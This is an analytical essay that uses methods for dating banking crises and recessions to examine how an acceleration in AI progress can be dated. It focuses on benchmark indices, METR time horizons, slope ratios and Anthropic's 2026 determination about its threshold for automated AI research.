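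Simple agreement would be misleading, because most years are calm and any two lists will agree about most of them. Chaudron and de Haan therefore used a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two lists agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. For example, Laeven and Valencia agree with Caprio's list of systemic crises on 89.2 percent of country-years. Given how many crisis years each list contains, chance alone would produce agreement on 76.3 percent. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the lists close:

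(0.892 − 0.763) / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 0.54

| Lists compared | Crisis years on first list | Crisis years on second list | Crisis years on both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caprio (all crises) and Reinhart–Rogoff | 484 | 467 | 408 | 0.83 |
| Caprio (systemic only) and Laeven–Valencia | 435 | 353 | 239 | 0.54 |
| Laeven–Valencia and Reinhart–Rogoff | 353 | 467 | 229 | 0.49 |

The highest figure is less impressive than it looks because Reinhart and Rogoff took many of their dates from Caprio's list. The lowest is low partly because Reinhart and Rogoff include smaller crises that Laeven and Valencia deliberately leave out. The middle figure is the most worrying because both lists are supposed to contain only systemic crises, yet they share only 44 percent of the years that at least one of them counts as a crisis.

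Some of this disagreement is about how long crises lasted, not whether they happened. Laeven and Valencia end every crisis after five years at most, and often date crises as shorter than Caprio does. Start dates also differ. Reinhart and Rogoff date the American savings and loan crisis, in which many mortgage lenders failed, from 1984 to 1991, while Caprio dates it from 1988 to 1991. Laeven and Valencia limit it to 1988, and Romer and Romer find distress only from early 1990 to early 1992.

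These differences can change what economists conclude about causes. A recession in 1990 might have caused the crisis if the crisis began that year, but not if it began in 1984.

To find the best dates, Chaudron and de Haan measured how many banks failed and how large their losses were in four disputed crises, in the United States, Japan, Norway and Turkey. They concluded that Laeven and Valencia's list was the most accurate. The evidence is useful but comes from only four cases, and the test used its own cutoff of 10 percent of the banking sector's assets or equity. Economists who think a crisis starts when lending falls sharply, rather than when banks fail, could reasonably choose other dates.

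### Does the choice of list change the cost of a crisis?

Baron and colleagues combined seven lists of banking crises into one of roughly 300. They added crises they had uncovered using bank share prices, and removed any for which they could find neither a 30 percent fall in bank shares nor evidence of bank runs or widespread bank failures. Many of the entries they removed were typing mistakes or historical errors, and others were currency problems that hardly affected banks.

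The aftermath of a crisis looked slightly worse on the revised list than on the older ones, largely because the events that Baron and colleagues removed had milder aftermaths. This contradicted critics' suspicion that the older lists exaggerated the damage by favoring dramatic crises. The method may have contributed to the result, since it relies partly on large falls in bank shares, which tend to come before deeper recessions. But Baron and colleagues kept events without such a fall if there was other good evidence for them, which limits the bias.

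Romer and Romer's work suggests that the choice of list matters less than the choice of countries and years. In their 2015 paper, a moderate crisis in an advanced country led to a fall in output of 3 to 4 percent, and the same method gave smaller falls with the older lists. Romer and Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, extended the data to 2012 and found that results from the different lists were not dramatically different. With the 2008 crisis included, GDP fell by about 6 percent at its lowest point. Leaving out Greece alone reduced that estimate by more than a percentage point.

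## Can a speed-up in AI progress be dated from test scores?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Economists who date recessions can use official monthly figures for employment and income, but no agency publishes anything similar for AI. The closest substitutes are two series from research organizations. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single number, and METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

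In one respect, a speed-up in AI progress is harder to date than a recession, because the data contain no peak to mark its start. Scores were already rising and simply rise more steeply, so the date depends on which lines an analyst fits to them.

### Putting different tests on one scale

AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored problems. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

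Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, a model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on the ARC-AGI benchmark, but about 35 points on WeirdML.

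In an invented example, two tests have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130. Model X takes both tests and scores 73 percent on the easier and 27 percent on the harder. According to the formula, X is about 10 points above the easier test and 10 points below the harder one, so its capability is 140 and the harder test's difficulty is 150. Model Y takes only the harder test and scores 62 percent, which puts it at about 155. Model Z takes only the easier test and scores 50 percent, which puts it at 130. Y is 25 points ahead of Z, although they took different tests.

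The calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation ignores release dates, so any steady trend over time comes from the scores, not the method.

The formula also shows why a saturated test hardly helps. On the easier test in the example, going from 50 to 51 percent raises the estimate of a model's capability by 0.4 points, while going from 98 to 99 percent raises it by 7. A few badly written questions could change a top model's estimate by that much.

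### Measuring ability in human hours

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's difficulty by the average time taken by the people who succeed. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent.

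A two-hour horizon means that a model can do about half of the METR tasks that take people two hours, though the model usually works several times faster. The same success rate may not hold for all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most real work depends on knowledge of a particular project and on other people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

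A constant doubling time produces a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so analysts can look for the line to steepen, as they do with the index. The two series usually agree, and Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85 percent of the variation in models' horizons on that scale. But both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, so their agreement is only limited evidence that AI has improved as quickly at other work.

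The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

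An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without making it steeper, so it would not create a false speed-up. But it would change the date when the trend crosses a fixed threshold, such as a 40-hour horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 would move that date by more than four months. ErnestScribbler also mentions a possible error that could affect the pace. If METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, the recorded times may understate how hard those tasks are.

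### Fitting two lines

The simplest way to date a speed-up is to fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones. The date when the slope changes is the breakpoint, and the later slope divided by the earlier one is the slope ratio. A ratio of 2 means progress became twice as fast.

Suppose a company releases six models, each better than the last:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
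|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month of release | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Score | 100 | 103 | 106 | 110 | 113 | 122 |

Model 6 looks like a break from the trend. To measure the break, an analyst chooses one model as the breakpoint, then fits one line to the scores up to and including that model and another to the scores from that model onward.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
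|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 1.7 |
| Model 4 | 13.2 | 24.0 | 1.8 |
| Model 5 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 2.7 |

If the company had promised to act when progress doubled, moving the breakpoint from model 4 to model 5 would decide whether it had to act. The move leaves the earlier slope unchanged but raises the later one, because the second line then has only two points and depends entirely on the large gain from model 5 to model 6. An error in model 6's score would therefore have a large effect. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one would be 1.8 if the true score were 119 and 3.6 if it were 125.

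An analyst can let a computer find the breakpoint that best fits the scores instead of choosing one. Ho and colleagues tested this method on simulated data. When the pace of progress doubled across all models and the scores were moderately noisy, the method detected the change within two to three months. But when the data contained no speed-up, it still found one 38 percent of the time on average, and up to 54 percent in some versions. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate. Their simulations also included hundreds of models, far more than any one company has.

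### Anthropic's slope ratios in April 2026

Anthropic used a version of this method to assess Claude Mythos Preview. It built its own index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these were internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores or compare them directly with Epoch AI's. Anthropic based the trend only on its own models that had advanced its frontier, which left few data points.

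The company tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it at the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. As in the invented example, the earlier slope hardly changed, and almost all the difference came from the later slope, which was fitted to very few points. Growth was faster after all three breakpoints, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The range includes a doubling, and a small error could put the lowest ratio well under 2 or slightly over it.

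The error bars on Mythos Preview's score were also wide. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, to see how much the scores moved. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so few could measure it precisely. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

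Anthropic also refitted the index as of each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. This is a good safeguard against hindsight, similar to testing a recession formula on the figures economists had at the time. The check would be more useful to outsiders if Anthropic had published how often the index gave a false alarm for earlier models.

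METR also ran short of hard tests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, which equals roughly 13 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in its November update help, but long tasks are expensive to test on people, and METR has more often had to estimate how long people would take to do them.

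The choice of tests can even change which model is ahead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 on software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1. On an index limited to software, Astra would therefore not have been an advance. The long-run trend is less sensitive to the choice of tests. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the typical estimate of annual progress barely changed.

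### A jump or a new trend?

When an impressive model comes out, nobody can tell from the scores so far whether it is the start of faster progress or a one-time jump. Suppose the company in the invented example releases a seventh model three months after the sixth. A score of 131 would mean the faster pace has continued, while a score of 125 would mean that progress has returned to roughly its old pace and model 6 was a jump.

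The slope ratio also falls slowly after a jump. With the breakpoint at model 5 and a score of 125 for model 7, the ratio is still 1.8. If model 8 then scores 128, the ratio is about 1.5, even though progress has been back at its old pace for two releases.

Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the change would last. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Opus 4.7, which was about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was a less capable model and did not advance the frontier, so it did not enter the calculation, and its result did not show that progress had slowed again.

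Later evidence made a lasting change more likely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress with access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Even with seven more months of evidence, the interval included speed-ups well short of a doubling. A slope ratio also cannot establish whether AI caused the change.

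The ratio also depends on which date is used for each model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. In the invented example, moving the date of model 6 six weeks earlier would halve the gap since model 5 and double the ratio from 2.7 to 5.5. The date when each model was ready would reflect technical progress better, but companies seldom publish it, and some strong models are never released. METR's public series also has gaps, because METR doesn't have the staff to test every important release.

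### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

With data on more models over a longer period, analysts can compare several possible patterns. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. One was a single straight line, which would mean no acceleration. Others included two lines with a breakpoint, two separate lines for different kinds of model, and curves that keep getting steeper. To compare them, they fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict later scores, then added one more data point and repeated. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. This is a stricter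 test than checking which curve fits best after the fact, because it penalizes overfitting.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of an acceleration. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study could not establish exactly how fast progress had become. It also could not separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in the same months, including more computing power for answering questions and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

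WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

Even where the evidence for an acceleration is strong, its date is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a breakpoint in April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning model, with a slope ratio of about 1.95, just below their cutoff of 2. Including data from before 2023 moved the break to the middle of 2024 and lowered the ratio to about 1.7. One possible reason for the early date is that the method fits a bend rather than a jump, so the steeper line may start too early, so that it reaches the higher scores that follow. Progress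 may also have sped up gradually, as Epoch AI points out, in which case no single month would be correct.

These studies support dating the acceleration to 2024, but not to a particular month. That may be precise enough for a retrospective date, but the studies came far too late to identify the acceleration as it happened.

### Why the gains cluster in checkable tasks

The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, and that a computer can check many of the answers. Automatic checking makes both reinforcement learning and benchmarking easier, because a program can score thousands of attempts without an expert. An index that relies heavily on these subjects can therefore rise faster than AI's usefulness in other work.

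METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own work. None met its standard for an employee, although two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

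These results concern how good models are, not how fast they are improving. A model can fall short of a professional and still be catching up quickly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) challenges the pace of improvement more directly. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies, he found that time horizons predicted from index scores were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed, at an 80 percent success rate. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest.

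Naam's multiples depend on converting one measure into another, and work inside a company often requires knowledge that METR's tasks deliberately leave out. A few months of data from one company are also a weak basis for a trend. But his comparison is a good reason not to assume that a speed-up on benchmarks means an equal speed-up in research.

How much this matters depends on the danger. An attacker who uses AI to break into a computer system can usually see whether the attempt worked, so checkable benchmarks may be a fairly good guide to hacking ability. AI research also involves choosing which questions to pursue and recognizing misleading results, and benchmarks are much weaker evidence of those skills.

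## How was Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research judged in 2026?

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how much AI contributes to research, and benchmarks are weak evidence of that. In February, April and August 2026, the company concluded that its models had not crossed this threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on what it expected from future models. In a document dated November 9, it had written that it did not consider its newest model to have crossed the threshold.

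### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic gives the threshold's current wording in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July. The threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company assesses only AI research, partly because faster progress there could quickly lead to the dangers in the other fields.

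Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. One is full replacement, in which its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to other factors such as more staff or more computing power.
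- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models, so one unusually good release cannot raise the required pace.

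Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently. Together these have the same effect as a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubled progress would produce two years of such gains in one year, which is an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

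### Why a fourfold productivity gain may not double progress

In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members because its models had saturated most of the relevant tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the coarse answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It urged Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which change before the capabilities of finished models do.

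The April decision about Claude Mythos Preview was harder, because the model was clearly above the earlier trend. The slope ratios Anthropic calculated ran from just under 2 to more than 4, so it could not rule out a doubling from the pace alone. In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, because it attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". It also gave examples of work in which the model fell short of its researchers, and surveyed 18 staff members.

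Anthropic estimated that AI was making its staff roughly four times as productive, which may be only just enough to double progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple economic model. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster workers soon have to wait for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace at which algorithms improve rises with the square root of labor, so four times the labor makes algorithms improve twice as fast.

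Better algorithms are also only one source of progress. In Anthropic's example, algorithmic efficiency and computing power each triple in a normal year, for a total gain of 9-fold. If algorithms improved at twice the usual pace, they would become 9 times as efficient, and the total gain would be 27-fold if computing power still tripled. That is three triplings instead of two, so overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require four triplings, or an 81-fold gain. Algorithms would then have to improve at three times their usual pace, which would take nine times the labor.

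The result depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If labor had a weight of about 80 percent instead of 50, a fourfold gain would be enough. Cotra estimates that doubling progress would take a 4- to 9-fold gain in labor at first, rising to perhaps 10-fold by November because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Productivity is also hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In October, staff answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR treated the polls as very loose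 evidence.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next full assessment was its August risk report, which covered its models as of July 15. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observed that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but that its best task-based tests were saturated and it seemed less sure than before.

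Zinner quotes the key finding that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic remained fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it now believed that its models were "a key factor" in the faster pace continuing into the summer. This weakened its main reason for concluding in April that the threshold had not been met, so the August decision depended much more on whether the speed-up had reached a factor of 2.

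Brinsa reports that in the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

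The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken "less than a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the figures could not show whether Anthropic's true factor was above or below 2.

This is the main reason METR's November 5 review found it plausible that the July models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

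### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR based the review on a wider investigation published the same day. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October, and did roughly the work of 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for this, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

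Most of the team agreed that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends on how METR analyzed it:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
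| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa explains that the interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison. This matters because the policy's baseline is the *fastest* extended progress without AI, and METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may not have been Anthropic's fastest.

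Data on unreleased models made the speed-up look more lasting. According to Mowshowitz, including them makes it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump after which progress returned to its old pace, as someone could from public models alone. Mowshowitz also lists the rising estimates of the speed-up. Anthropic reported at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model, and METR then estimated 1.9 times.

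Outsiders can't check most of this. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. This concern is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere is part of what the threshold is meant to guard against, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. METR's access was also limited. It worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

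### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a description of its business and its risks, and it can update the description until the sale. Anthropic filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner compared what the three versions said about the threshold:

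| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterward |
| November 2 | It had already failed to identify one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

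The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, seems to contradict the last of these. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

Both statements can be true because full replacement can be judged for a particular model, while dramatic acceleration describes the pace at which a series of models improves. No single model can cross the acceleration part of the threshold. A system card covers one model, so it is a poor place to look for a judgment about acceleration.

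The November 10 decision relied on the words "observe or expect". Including expectations helps because test scores show a speed-up late. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on January 1. In July, an analyst who measures progress over the previous 12 months would find it only 1.5 times as fast as before, because half of that period was at the old pace. The analyst would not find a full doubling until the next January. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators" like these.

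But the wording doesn't specify how soon the doubling has to come or how likely it has to be. On a literal reading, a company that expected AI to double the pace of progress by 2035 would already have met the condition. Anthropic presumably means something much sooner. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. So outsiders cannot tell why its wording changed from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days.

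Forecasts of the speed-up have also varied widely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the condition depends on expectations, two honest companies with the same data could reach opposite decisions because their forecasters disagree.

### When did Anthropic cross the threshold?

At least five dates are defensible:

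| Date | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The faster trend begins around here in METR's main analysis |
| July 15, 2026 | METR finds it plausible that the models of this date had crossed |
| October 2026 | METR judges the pace to be about double, a full year after the faster trend began |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic makes its only positive determination |
| Some later date | The expected models exist and anyone with the data can check whether progress doubled |

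October 2025 is the closest equivalent to the turning points that NBER names for recessions, but it is probably the weakest choice of date. METR and Anthropic both think that factors other than AI contributed heavily to the speed-up in late 2025. The trend may have steepened then without meeting the second part of the definition, and AI's share of the cause may have grown gradually over the following year.

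October 2026 is the most defensible retrospective date for an *observed* doubling. Anthropic defines doubling by comparing progress over one year with progress over two, and the first full year of faster progress was complete that month. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, and its team was not unanimous.

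November 10 is the date of a decision, not of a change in the models. NBER's committee avoids confusing the two by giving the month of a peak separately from the day it announces the peak. Unlike the committee's dates, Anthropic's threshold is supposed to prompt action, so it makes sense for the company to act on a forecast. It would help if Anthropic also published the date by which it expected the doubling, so that others could later judge whether the November decision was a false alarm.

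### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

The evidence is weakest on whether AI, rather than something else, caused the faster progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

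Anthropic employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

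Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI. The causes of its progress also interact. A new employee who uses Claude may be several times as productive as one who does not, and it isn't obvious how to divide credit for the extra work between hiring and AI. Similarly, an AI that can program experiments quickly is more useful when there is more computing power to run them.

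The definition makes the problem worse, because the result can depend on which baseline an evaluator uses. Suppose METR's central guesses are right, so that progress is 2.0 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would be twice as fast as it was before, but only about 1.7 times (2.0 / 1.2) as fast as it would be today without AI.

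Under the policy, Anthropic must compare progress with "the rate we'd expect" without significant AI contributions, which could mean either the old trend or today's pace with AI's help removed. Anthropic probably means the old trend. If the baseline excluded only AI's help, any progress above it would be due to AI by definition, and the policy would not need a separate condition about the cause. But on the second, stricter reading, METR's central figures would fall short of the threshold.

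The standard of proof for attribution is low, since a substantial role for AI only has to be "plausible", and METR's evidence seems to meet it easily. A low standard makes sense for an early warning, because a company that waited for proof of the cause might never get it. It also makes the November determination much weaker than a finding that AI has doubled the pace of research, although people could easily mistake it for one.

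The remaining part of the definition, that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration, has received less attention. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Cotra's model is a reason for caution, because if each new idea takes more work than the last, AI has to keep making researchers more productive just to maintain the faster pace.

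### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind looked at a similar question and reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI could still be a major cause of that progress if research is getting harder and AI is doing just enough extra work to keep the pace steady. Anthropic's threshold would not count this case, because it also requires the pace to double.

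The pace of progress may also actually differ between the two companies. But the estimate at Anthropic alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, so a difference in methods alone could produce opposite conclusions.

### What the determination changed

Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold for automated AI research calls for a set of company plans, including ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, systematic tests of how its models behave, and an "eyes on everything" system. That system would record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, including misconduct by employees or the models themselves. Anthropic's determination did not lead it to pause development or withdraw a model.

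Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic had planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed a version of this goal, focused on safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule. That was five weeks before the determination, so the determination can't have caused it.

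Anthropic also says that at this point every developer in the industry should be able to argue convincingly that neither teams backed by powerful states nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use its models or stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. After the determination, it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

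The modest consequences probably made the threshold easier to declare, as Anthropic had intended when it rewrote its policy. Anthropic declared it early, based on a forecast, while it was trying to sell shares. But outsiders have less reason to care about the declaration because so little follows automatically from it.

Meeting the threshold should automatically trigger outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. Anthropic's policy requires this review once a report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold as a company but declined to say that its newest model had. Under a literal reading of the policy, that conclusion might not trigger the requirement until Anthropic applies it to a particular model, although the company separately plans outside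 review of its reports at this threshold.

According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, Anthropic wrote in the November 2 filing that it was considering a policy update to preserve human control, and that it had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human oversight. Version 3.4 of the policy was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2.

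## What would a multi-indicator rule for an AI threshold look like?

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 depended heavily on one measure, the pace of progress, and reasonable estimates of it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. A rule that counts several indicators, as Laeven and Valencia's three-of-six test for banking crises does, would depend less on any one of them. The illustrative rule below is meant to determine whether AI is substantially speeding up AI research at a particular company. Its indicators come from published proposals, but its cut-offs, its way of combining the indicators and the data are invented, and nobody has tested it.

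### Translating depth, diffusion and duration

NBER's committee judges a recession by how far activity falls, how widely the fall spreads and how long it lasts. Each criterion has only a rough equivalent for AI research.

For AI, depth becomes the size of the change, such as how much faster a company's models are improving. A recession's depth is the fall from a peak that is visible in the data. AI scores keep rising, so somebody has to choose a baseline, and that choice can determine whether the threshold is met. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested comparing the pace of progress with that of 2022 to 2024. But progress sped up during 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Compared with the years before that speedup, progress in 2025 would have looked dramatically faster even if AI had done no research.

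An index can rank models correctly even if its scale is uneven, but "twice as fast" only makes sense if a gain of 10 points means about as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

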